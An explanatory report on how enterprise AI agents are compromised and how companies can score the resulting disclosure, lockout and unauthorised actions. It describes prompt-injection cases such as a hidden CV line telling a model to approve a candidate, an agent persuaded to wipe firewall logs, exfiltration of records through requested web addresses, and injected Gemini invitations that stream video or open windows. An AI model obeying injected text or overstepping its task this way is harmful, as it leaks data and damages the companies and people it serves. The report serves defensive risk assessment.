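# Account lockouts, data loss and unauthorised actions by compromised AI agents: assessing the impact on companies

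## What connected agents are and how they are compromised

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A chatbot can write a travel plan, for example, while an agent can also check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). Companies now use agents for office work such as answering customers, processing invoices and installing software updates. For this work, agents need access to email, files, customer records and the identity systems that control who can log in to what. An outsider who gains influence over an agent also gains some of that access. Security specialists disagree about how a company should measure the possible damage.

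Microsoft, whose Entra service manages corporate accounts, describes an agent as having four parts: a model, a memory, a set of tools and an orchestration layer, the program that runs the other three in a cycle. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes each step of this cycle. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The program first sends the model a context containing the company's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's output selects a tool. The program calls that tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again, repeating the cycle until the task ends. The model therefore receives whatever a tool returns in the same context as the company's own instructions.

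A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service, such as email or a customer database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common format that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By the time Kong and colleagues wrote, hundreds of firms had adopted it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A single connector often allows several actions with very different consequences. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, distinguishes between searching support tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering the service. A company's approval of a familiar product does not by itself cover all four actions.

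### Tokens and scopes

The service behind a connector commonly checks an access token to decide whether to accept the agent's requests. The token is a string of characters that an authorisation server issues and the agent's software attaches to each request. As Jones and Hardt explain in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (2012), it represents the access someone granted, including its extent and duration. Scopes are the named permissions within that grant, such as reading a mailbox or creating a draft. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a typical token identifies the agent, the person it acts for, the service that should accept the token and the scopes. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

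An agent can act for a user or under its own identity. When it acts for a user, the user logs in through a browser and approves the permissions. The server then sends the agent's software a code, which the software exchanges for a token after proving its own identity. The user's password never passes through the agent. Microsoft's tokens for this delegated access contain the user's identifier, the agent's identifier and a marker that the actor is an agent. When an agent acts under its own identity, an administrator grants it permissions, which stay the same whoever is using it.

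An agent that runs on broad company credentials can give people access they would not otherwise have. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes one such agent that helps developers across a company. A developer with no right to open a particular code repository can have the agent fetch its contents, and so can anyone who has taken over that developer's account. Tokens limited to each user's own rights would prevent this, though Goel expects them to complicate administration and reduce the agent's autonomy.

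A valid token also does not establish what the agent should use it for. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal. The supplier and the amount may both fall within the agent's permissions, but signing contracts was never part of its task.

### One email, step by step

In a harmless case, a customer emails a company to ask when an order will arrive, and an agent drafts a reply for an employee to send.

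| Step | What happens | Where the outsider's text enters | What authority the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's software opens the email | The whole message enters the model's context | Permission to read the mailbox |
| 2 | The model selects a lookup of the sender's record | The message influences the choice | None yet |
| 3 | The software sends the request to the customer database, which returns the record | The record may include text the customer once typed | Permission to read customer records |
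| 4 | The model composes a reply and the software saves it as a draft | Message and record both influence the wording | Permission to create drafts |
| 5 | An employee reads the draft and sends it | The draft may repeat the outsider's words | None: the employee sends it |

After step 3, the context contains both an outsider's words and protected information. The employee's check comes two steps later and covers only the sending of the reply. OpenAI says of a nearly identical agent that independent approval can limit what goes out in the reply, but cannot undo the reading of a sensitive record or stop disclosure through some other action. If this agent could also fetch web pages, for instance, it could send data to an outside server by including it in the address of a page it requests, and the draft would not show it.

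### Four routes to compromise

An agent is compromised when an outsider steers its actions. In the example, the most direct way to do this is through step 1, because the email could contain text that the model follows as though the company had written it. Security researchers call such text a prompt injection, or an indirect prompt injection when it is in content the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) describes a recruiter's system in which a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

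David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, to which colleagues compare it. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict the next token (here a fragment of text, unrelated to access tokens) from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Training and filters can make prompt injections succeed less often, but he doubts that anyone will eliminate them as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

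An attacker with access to an agent can also use direct persuasion, which means simply asking it to take a harmful action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an agent that installs software patches has write access to every file. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its permissions allow both and no control takes account of who made the request. Any customer could try the same with an agent that serves the public. Persuasion and injection are hard to tell apart when an agent answers email, because the message is both the request and the content. A company that counts incidents by how the agent was compromised will need a rule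 for such cases.

An attacker can also compromise an agent by tampering with one of its tools, without sending the agent a message. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. A tampered tool can also send instructions back to the model along with its results, and attackers can publish malicious tools under names close to those of legitimate ones. A tool can also become riskier without any tampering. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after an update.

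An attacker who steals an agent's token can bypass the model and send requests directly to the connected service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this risk when organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash dump and reuses it for a different transaction. They recommend using credentials that expire quickly and giving the model no access to them, so that injected text cannot make it reveal them. Even a model that could not be manipulated would not stop an attacker who already has a token. Shutting down the agent may not help either, because a token already issued can remain valid.

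### The confused deputy

When an attack does go through the model, the attacker lacks the authority to act and uses the agent's instead. This is known as the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler wrote debugging output over it, and the company lost the billing information.

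Hardy traced the accident to the compiler drawing authority from both the user who ran it and the permission attached to the program. The compiler could not specify which of the two a given write should rely on. He proposed handing over the file and the permission to write to it as one object, called a capability, so that debugging output could go only where the user was entitled to put it.

The remedy works only if the program can keep the two purposes apart. A model with a customer's email and the company's instructions in one context cannot do so reliably, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Ordinary code around the model can still refuse an action, and he trusts that more than attempts to keep malicious text out. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party,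 its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the agent in the email example could look up only what the customer was entitled to see, and the company would first have to verify that the sender was the customer.

A log can be accurate and still not reveal a confused-deputy attack. In the procurement scenario, the payments appear under a trusted agent's identity, which the agencies expect to delay detection. Kasselman and colleagues want each deployment to record at least the agent, the user behind it, the resource, the requested action, the authorisation decision and the time. All of these can be correct after an injection, because the agent did make the request with a valid token and the service did allow it. The list does not include the source of the text that led the model to choose the action. Investigators can recover that source only if the company also kept the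 context. OpenAI recommends keeping the relevant parts but notes that stored prompts can create privacy obligations. Logs are less reliable when an attacker uses a stolen token, because they attribute the attacker's requests to an agent that did not make them.

### Disclosure, cross-service action and lockout

Information security has long divided harm into three types. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them as loss of confidentiality, meaning unauthorised disclosure; loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised modification or destruction; and loss of availability, meaning disruption of access or use. An organisation rates the potential effect of each as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

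Disclosure is a loss of confidentiality in which protected information reaches anyone not entitled to it. It is also exfiltration if the attacker has the data moved to a place they control. People use "data loss" both for leaked data, which the company still has, and for deleted data, which it may not. Under NIST's scheme, deletion is a loss of integrity. It is also a loss of availability while staff need the data and cannot get it, as was the case with Hardy's billing file.

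Lockout is a rightful user's loss of access to an account for any reason, and it is an availability problem. An attacker may cause it by changing a password, or the company may cause it by suspending accounts to contain an incident. Account takeover, in which an outsider controls an account, often locks out the owner and usually threatens confidentiality and integrity as well. How easily an agent could cause this depends on its permissions. Microsoft blocks agents in Entra from holding certain high-risk permissions, including one that grants full control of all user accounts.

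A cross-service action is an action in one service triggered by content or access in another. The term describes the path of an attack rather than its result, so it does not fit under any one heading. An email can cause an agent to change the customer database, which damages integrity, to post a customer's file elsewhere, which damages confidentiality, or to disable a login, which damages availability. An assessment that lists cross-service action as a separate kind of harm beside disclosure and lockout will count some incidents twice.

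### Impact, likelihood and the object of the rating

The ratings of low, moderate and high describe impact, which is the harm done if an event happens, regardless of how probable the event is. Likelihood is how probable the event is over a stated period or number of attempts. For a company that receives hostile email every day, a 1% chance per hostile email is a much greater risk than a 1% chance per year. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as typically a function of both impact and likelihood.

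NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are applied. Those measures can reduce either the likelihood of a compromise or its impact. A filter that catches most injected text makes a compromise less likely but no less harmful. Removing the agent's access to payment details limits the harm, even though the filter still fails as often as before. David C advises companies to treat prompt injection as a permanent residual risk, and to reconsider using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

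The definitions do not settle what a company should rate. NIST's guide allows an analysis to start from vulnerabilities, from threats, or from assets and the impact on them, and specialists in agent security have divided along similar lines. A company can rate the flaw, such as a defect in a connector that lets injected text through. A supplier can then fix it, and every customer can use the same score. But Goel's company-wide agent does its damage without any software vulnerability, so there is no flaw to score. A company can also rate the attack, by what an outsider has to do and what the attempt achieves. Or it can rate the deployment by its effective blast radius, OpenAI's term for the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The same injected email might produce an odd draft at one company and a reset password at another. Those who would rate the deployment want to measure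 that difference, while those who would rate the flaw or the attack want a score that also applies outside a single company.

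## Scoring the flaw or scoring the attack

A company may run software from dozens of suppliers and hear of new flaws in it every week. It cannot fix them all at once, and few companies have the staff to judge how serious each one is. Scoring flaws solves much of this problem because someone who knows the product well, usually the supplier, rates each flaw once on a public scale. Every customer can then compare it with flaws in other products and patch the worst first. Customers do not have to reveal anything about their own systems, and one fix from the supplier helps all of them.

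The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports the teams who respond to security incidents, owns the scale. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) requires anyone who publishes a score to include a line of abbreviations recording each judgement behind it. A customer who doubts a 9.3 can check whether the analyst assumed, for example, that the attacker needs no login. Flaws in agents already have CVSS scores, including 9.3 for EchoLeak and 7.5 for ShareLeak, both in Microsoft products.

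Customers can also adjust a score to reflect what attackers are doing. The CVSS SIG, the FIRST group responsible for the standard, estimates in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued flaws have known exploits. By default, scores are calculated as though every flaw had a working exploit. A company can check a free list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and lower the scores of flaws that have no known exploit, which leaves fewer to fix urgently.

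### How CVSS rates impact

A supplier normally publishes a Base score, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much harm follows. Five metrics cover ease of exploitation: where the attacker can attack from, what defences they must get past, whether the attack depends on particular conditions, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part.

Six more metrics cover impact. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, first in the vulnerable system and then in subsequent systems. The vulnerable system contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are any others the attack harms. FIRST includes human safety among the subsequent systems.

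This division suits agents because much of the damage from a compromised agent occurs in the services connected to it. Suppose an injected email leads an agent to disable an employee's login. The agent is the vulnerable system and continues to work, so the analyst rates its own loss of availability as None. The identity service is a subsequent system, and the lockout counts as a loss of availability there. If the agent also sends a customer's file to an outside server, the analyst records a loss of confidentiality in the customer database. The score reflects a cross-service action only through the harm it causes.

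The Base score describes a reasonable worst case across all customers. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the product well. If an attack works only in a certain configuration, the analyst must assume that the customer has that configuration. Customers can then refine the score with Threat metrics, which cover the state of exploitation, and Environmental metrics, which cover their own systems and defences. FIRST asks people to label each score with the metrics used, so that readers can distinguish a score from Base metrics alone (CVSS-B) from one that also includes Threat and Environmental metrics (CVSS-BTE).

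A CVSS score leaves out some factors even after a customer has refined it. FIRST's list of these includes the number of customers affected, monetary losses, regulatory requirements and damage to reputation. The attack complexity metric also excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. This suits prompt injection poorly, because the same text may fail several times before a model follows it.

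### OWASP's addition for agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software risks, argues that CVSS needs an addition for agents. It gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) therefore starts from the CVSS score and adds an amount for what the agent can do.

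The system is still a draft. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The project had planned version 1.0 for 2026, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025), but nothing later than 0.8 appears to have come out by early December.

Assessors first rate the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. The last column of the table shows OWASP's ratings for an online assistant whose goal an attacker gradually changes through prompt injection.

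| Factor | The agent scores 1 if | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud services or databases | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its planning and actions | 1 |
| Context | It makes decisions from a broad range of signals in its surroundings | 1 |
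| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely and guardrails are weak | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 |
| Persistence | It keeps memories from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | It can take on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works within a complex system of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

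The total is 6.5 out of 10. Assessors then use two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, partly because an attacker can often reuse a published prompt injection without programming. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the company has tested and can reliably enforce.

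In OWASP's example, the assistant gives inaccurate answers without alerting the company's monitoring. The attack is complex, requires a user to take an active part and causes only a low loss of confidentiality and integrity, so its CVSS score is 2.1 (Low). That is 7.9 below the maximum, and the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. Adding this to 2.1 gives 7.08. Since the example assumes no effective defences, the final score is 7.1 (High).

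OWASP advises companies in this position to restrict the agent, for instance by limiting its memory or autonomy, before they concentrate on the flaw. This is because a company that fixed the flaw completely and entered a CVSS score of 0 would still get an AIVSS score of 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3. The remaining score reflects the agent's capabilities, so a company that sorted its patches by AIVSS score could put effort into a patch that barely changed it.

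### Adding up ordinal scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. A higher score is meant to indicate a worse problem, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Companies should therefore not average the scores. OWASP also tells them to treat two scores in the same severity band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. The bands are Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0 and Low below that. Scores in different bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2, still count as different.

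The same warning ought to apply to the numbers that go into the formula. Adding the ten factors treats half a point of autonomy as equal to half a point of memory, and multiplying the total by the remaining gap treats every CVSS point as the same amount of severity. OWASP offers no evidence for either assumption. The same arithmetic decides which band a flaw falls into, so reading only the bands does not avoid the problem. The assistant has no tools to act with and needs a person to keep the conversation going, so an assessor could defensibly give it 0 for autonomy instead of 0.5. That would lower its score to 6.7 and its rating to Medium.

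The bands also do little to separate OWASP's ten worked examples. CVSS rates three of them Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. A company with all ten findings would have seven rated Critical, so the ratings would give it little help in deciding where to start. If it had strong defences against all ten, AIVSS would multiply each score by 0.67. Even a 10 would become 6.7, and all ten findings would be rated Medium, with scores between 4.7 and 6.7. An assessor's opinion of the defences can therefore matter more than any feature of the flaw. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says its contributors settled on it by consensus, pending data from companies.

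In OWASP's defence, its examples mostly involve powerful agents and all assume weak or absent mitigations, so a company's real findings would probably be more varied. The project is also working on a decision tree, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that would use a series of questions to lead companies to a decision about each flaw. That seems to suit ordinal judgements better than addition and multiplication do, although OWASP intends to keep the scores alongside the tree.

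The tools factor is also flawed because it gives an agent with read-only tools a score of 0, the same as an agent with no outside access. An agent that can read every mailbox and customer record can disclose a great deal without changing anything. The CVSS confidentiality metrics should capture this danger if the analyst includes the connected services.

Analysts may disagree about what counts as part of the vulnerable system. In another of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent at a water plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. OWASP rates the impact on subsequent systems as None for all three types of harm because it treats the supply as part of the vulnerable system. However, FIRST counts human safety as a subsequent system, and OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the agent can reach. An analyst who drew the boundary elsewhere would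 enter different values for the same event. This weakens the claim that a flaw score means the same thing whoever produces it, though readers can see the disagreement in the published line of abbreviations.

### Scoring the attack instead

OWASP's categories also contain attacks with very different consequences. Its worked example of "goal and instruction manipulation" is the assistant that gives inaccurate answers. The same category includes an attacker who poses as a desperate customer of a financial firm and persuades the firm's agent to skip a 24-hour security wait and hand over control of an account. A company that applied the 7.1 to its own customer-service agent would be using a score calculated for inaccurate answers.

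Those who score attacks rate each outcome separately. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) does this for Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar, open apps and control devices in the home. Every attack in the paper began with text injected into something an outsider could share with the user, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a document. The outcomes ranged from spam to live video of the user. A single score for the injection would have to reflect the worst of these. Separate scores show which outcomes most need a confirmation step or a tighter permission. This is useful for a weakness that, if David C is right, no patch will fully remove.

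Their method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The assessor first rates the attack's financial, operational, safety and privacy impacts as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. For example, a financial loss below $100 is minor, and one above $10,000 is critical. A deleted meeting is a minor operational impact because the user can easily restore it, while an account takeover is critical. Exfiltration of emails or passwords is a critical privacy impact.

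The highest of the four ratings becomes the impact score, so the assessor does not have to decide how many dollars a loss of privacy is worth. Using the highest rating also keeps three negligible ratings from lowering the score when the fourth is critical, as they would in an average.

For likelihood, the assessor does take an average. Six factors each receive 0 to 3 points, with more points for an easier attack: the equipment, expertise, advance knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely, 1.8 as likely, 1.2 as moderately likely and 0.6 as unlikely. Anything lower is very unlikely. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

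| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

In one of the attacks, which exfiltrates email, the attacker sends a message containing injected text. When the user later asks the assistant about their inbox, the assistant opens a web address that includes the subject line of another email, and the attacker's server records it. Nassi and colleagues rate the privacy impact as critical and the other three impacts as negligible, so the impact score is critical.

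The attacker needs only a laptop (3 points) and the computing skills of a graduate (2). They can strike at any time (3), need to know the user's email address (2) and can prepare in less than a day (3). The user only has to do something routine (2). The six scores total 15 and average 2.5, which rates as very likely, and the matrix gives a risk of Critical.

Nassi and colleagues report 14 demonstrated scenarios. Four were rated Critical: exfiltrating emails, streaming video of the user, opening the windows of the user's home, and a worm that spreads through the user's contacts. Phishing and exfiltrating meeting details were rated Very High. Four scenarios were rated High, three Medium (including deleting calendar events) and one Low.

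The paper reports that 73% of the threats it analyses pose a High to Critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats it lists have that rating, or 71%. The published figure fits 11 out of 15, the result if video streaming is counted twice because one version began with an invitation and another with an email. The evidence for the 14 scenarios is also uneven. The paper relies on an earlier blog post for disinformation, and presents phishing and the worm as extensions of other attacks.

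The authors then estimated the risk that would remain with five defences in place:

- isolating the contexts of the assistant's component agents from one another
- checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules
- comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside data
- requiring confirmation for actions that involve outside data
- preventing one tool or component agent from setting off another

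The researchers judged that an attacker would then need specialist knowledge of AI (1 point), a cluster of powerful processors (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). The scores for opportunity and the user's part would stay at 3 and 2. The average likelihood score falls to 1.17, which is rated unlikely, and the risk from the email attack drops from Critical to Medium. Across all 14 scenarios, the remaining risk ranges from Very Low to Medium. The entire improvement comes from lower likelihood. Users could also reduce the impact by disabling parts of the assistant. The researchers encourage this but leave it out of the estimate because they want the assistant to be safe for people who never change their settings.

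### How far the Gemini ratings hold

The High and Critical ratings show what was possible in early 2025, but are little evidence of how vulnerable the assistants on sale now are. The assistants tested ran on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, and the researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's defences at the time were either ineffective or not yet in place. It has since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of injected text. Google says it checked these measures by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and that they worked.

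The lower ratings also do not describe Google's repaired product. Nassi and colleagues estimated them for their own set of five defences, which only partly overlaps with Google's, and did not attack an assistant that had all five. "Very Low to Medium" is a reasonable guess, but it is very close to a boundary. One more point on any factor except opportunity, which is already at its maximum, would raise the average to 1.33, for example if preparation took three weeks instead of several months. The attacks would then be moderately likely, and six of the 14 scenarios would return to High.

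Averaging also means that easy conditions can offset a prohibitive one. An attack that required spyware only a few organisations possess would score 0 for equipment, but with full marks on everything else it would average 2.5, the same as the email attack that anyone with a laptop and some training could carry out. Taking the lowest score, or multiplying the scores, would give such an obstacle more weight, but would also exaggerate the effect of one pessimistic judgement.

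The six factors measure how easy an attack is for the attacker. They do not cover how many people try it or how often the assistant follows the injected text, so "very likely" does not mean a high probability over a year or per attempt. Thirteen of the 14 Gemini attack scenarios have the same likelihood score. Phishing is the exception because the victim has to enter their details. Nearly all the variation in the final ratings therefore comes from impact.

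The impact levels are also coarse. The email demonstration exposed a subject line, but the rating would be no higher if the attacker had copied the entire mailbox. The psychological harm from disinformation is described as minor, which should produce a Medium in the matrix, but the risk is listed as Low. Such mistakes are easy to make when scoring by hand, so a company that adopts the method should have two people rate each attack separately.

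### What the supplier cannot see

The most serious objection to flaw scores is that a supplier cannot know which connectors each customer has granted. Two companies might use the same customer-service agent, one connecting it to a page of public answers and the other to email, customer records and the identity system. A flaw that lets injected text through would have the same Base score at both. The worst result at the first company might be an embarrassing reply, while at the second the agent could leak records or lock people out. OWASP has given more weight to permissions in its 2026 list of risks for language models, moving "excessive agency" from sixth to third place (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

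FIRST responds that a Base score was never meant to settle a company's priorities. The CVSS SIG acknowledges that suppliers may not know how customers deploy their products, and expects customers to supply the missing details through the Environmental metrics. In one example from its guide, a flaw has a Base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 when the system is put behind a firewall, then to 7.7 when an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack is added. It stays at 7.7 when the analyst also takes into account that the system runs only intermittently.

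Firewalls do little against an injected email that an agent is supposed to read. The impact metrics, which the customer may also adjust, are more relevant for agents. The first company in the example could set the impact on subsequent systems to None, since its agent is not connected to anything important. The second company would leave the ratings at High. The method can therefore represent the difference between the two companies, provided that someone assesses the ratings for each deployment.

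It is unclear how many companies set the Environmental metrics. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws, supplies Base metrics and leaves the Environmental ones to its users. CVSS SIG calls the value of extending the scores "often overlooked". To set the metrics properly, a company needs an up-to-date list of each agent's connectors, the data behind them and the controls that work. Compiling that list is much of the work of assessing the deployment directly. But the company can then reuse the list for every new flaw, which is an advantage of CVSS for companies that deal with hundreds of flaws.

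AIVSS partly accounts for connectors through its tools factor, and OWASP tells companies to reassess an agent whenever they add a tool or an outside integration. But the factor can have very little effect on the score of a severe flaw. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 to the score of a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 and only 0.06 to one that starts at 9.4. For severe flaws, nearly all the information about connectors has to come from the CVSS impact metrics, which the customer must first get right.

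Attack scores also depend on assumptions about the user's setup. The Critical rating for opening someone's windows applies only to users who have connected their windows to the assistant. The attacks that launch other apps worked only on Android devices. The user's settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears in the calendar, and the authors assume most people leave those settings at the default. A company therefore could not safely copy these ratings, or a Base score, into its own risk register.

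Attack scoring is the better method when there is no flaw to rescore, as with Goel's company-wide agent. An assessor could still rate a developer's request for forbidden code by what the developer needs to know and do and what the agent gives away.

### A scale for one person's losses

The attack scale has a different weakness for companies, because Nassi and colleagues designed it for private individuals. They list the assets at stake as the user's personal data, apps, devices, state of mind and present situation. A loss above $10,000 is critical, the highest level, because it would be a disaster for many households. For a large company, a misdirected payment of $12,000 may be a minor nuisance, yet it would receive the same rating as one of $12 million.

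The operational scale reaches its limit just as quickly. The takeover of one person's account is already rated critical, so the loss of every account in the company cannot rate any higher. According to the paper, an attacker can extend the attack to more people simply by sending more invitations or emails. Targeting a thousand employees takes hardly any extra work, but the company's losses could be far greater. The impact score does not reflect this difference because it covers a single victim.

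A company can replace the thresholds with amounts that suit its own finances and keep the matrix and the rule of taking the highest impact. Nassi and colleagues already rewrote a standard for cars to suit users of an assistant. Larger dollar thresholds would answer the complaint about $10,000 but would not fix the operational and privacy scales, which need levels for the number of accounts, the number of records and the length of an outage. The company would also have to add harms to other people, such as the customers whose data it holds.

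A company that made all these changes would have ratings that fit its own losses, but it could no longer compare them directly with another company's. CVSS keeps ratings comparable by leaving money out, so a High loss of availability means the same in a small firm as in a bank. As a result, neither can tell from the score what an outage would cost it.

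## Rating a deployment by what its agent can do

A company can assume that some flaw or attack will eventually succeed, rather than guess which one. It then works out the worst each agent could do with its access and ranks the agents accordingly. An agent that can reset passwords ranks near the top, and one that answers questions from a public web page ranks near the bottom, even if both run on the same model.

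The assumption is based on the weakness of the available defences. David C doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection, and OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a post about its Atlas browser, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, recommends treating the model as already breached and limiting the damage with controls outside it.

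### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's enterprise guide of August 2026 sets out three concepts for rating a deployment, as a quick supplement to a full threat analysis. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, every action it can take and everywhere it can send data. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still do with the company's security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can do before it needs another independent decision, such as an employee's approval.

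A company has to look in several places to find an agent's reachable surface. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers its own agents for businesses, the data an agent can reach depends on the permissions in each source system, the scopes of each app, the connectors and actions an administrator has enabled, and how the agent logs in. A company that checked only the list of connectors could miss a folder that someone shared with the whole firm.

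Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is fixing a bug when it finds instructions in the code repository to install unapproved software and disable a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions is a weak defence, while a repository rule that blocks the change, or a permission that lets the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code, is a strong one. The agent may still waste time, but its maximum completed effect is a harmful proposal that doesn't reach production.

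By the same logic, a filter that catches 99% of injected emails does not change the blast radius, although it lowers the residual risk as NIST defines it. How much a control appears to help depends on the measure used. Nassi and colleagues counted confirmation prompts as making attacks on Gemini less likely, but under OpenAI's definitions the same prompts would lower the maximum completed effect.

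### The customer-case agent

OpenAI applies the three concepts to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, much like the one that answered the customer's email about an order. The agent's reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the company. An employee's approval controls only whether a message is sent, so OpenAI recommends limiting both the data the agent can read and the effects it can have outside the company.

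The table extends the example to four possible setups.

| Setup | What the agent can reach | Worst effect without another decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends replies itself | All customer records and any email address | It emails many customers' records to an attacker |
| An employee approves each reply | All customer records, but only drafts | It copies records into summaries, drafts and logs that staff without access to those records may see |
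| An employee approves each reply, and the agent can fetch web pages | All customer records and any web address | It sends many records to an attacker's server inside web addresses |
| An employee approves each reply, and the agent can read only the open case | One customer's record at a time, and only drafts | It copies one customer's details into a draft or log |

Adding approval to the first setup greatly reduces the harm, but adding web access brings almost all of it back. A reviewer who assessed the web tool on its own might have seen nothing wrong with it. OpenAI advises companies to test capabilities in combination because access to sensitive data and a way to send it out are far more dangerous together. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the phrase in the title of the Sophos article, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

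The last setup is the safest, provided that the company enforces the per-case limit outside the model. If the agent chooses which case to open, an attacker's email can influence the choice. An attacker who sent 500 emails naming 500 customers might then get the agent to read 500 records, one at a time, so the company also needs to limit the total number of records the agent can read.

How well approval works also depends on what the employee can see. OpenAI wants reviewers to see an action's proposed effect, the resource it affects and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. An employee shown only the text of a polite reply could easily miss an extra address in the CC line.

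### Rating an incident

OpenAI applies the same concepts to incidents, which it defines as failures or misuse that create, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. A company should base an incident's severity on both the effective blast radius and the completed effect, by establishing what changed, what remains active and whether other deployments may be exposed.

Suppose an injected email leads the customer-case agent to try to send 300 records to an unknown server, and a network rule blocks the request. The attempt has no completed effect, but if a second team runs the same agent without the network rule, the same email may have worked there. A company that looked only at the completed effect would close the incident too early. But if it rated incidents only by blast radius, it would treat every failed attempt on a powerful agent as a major incident.

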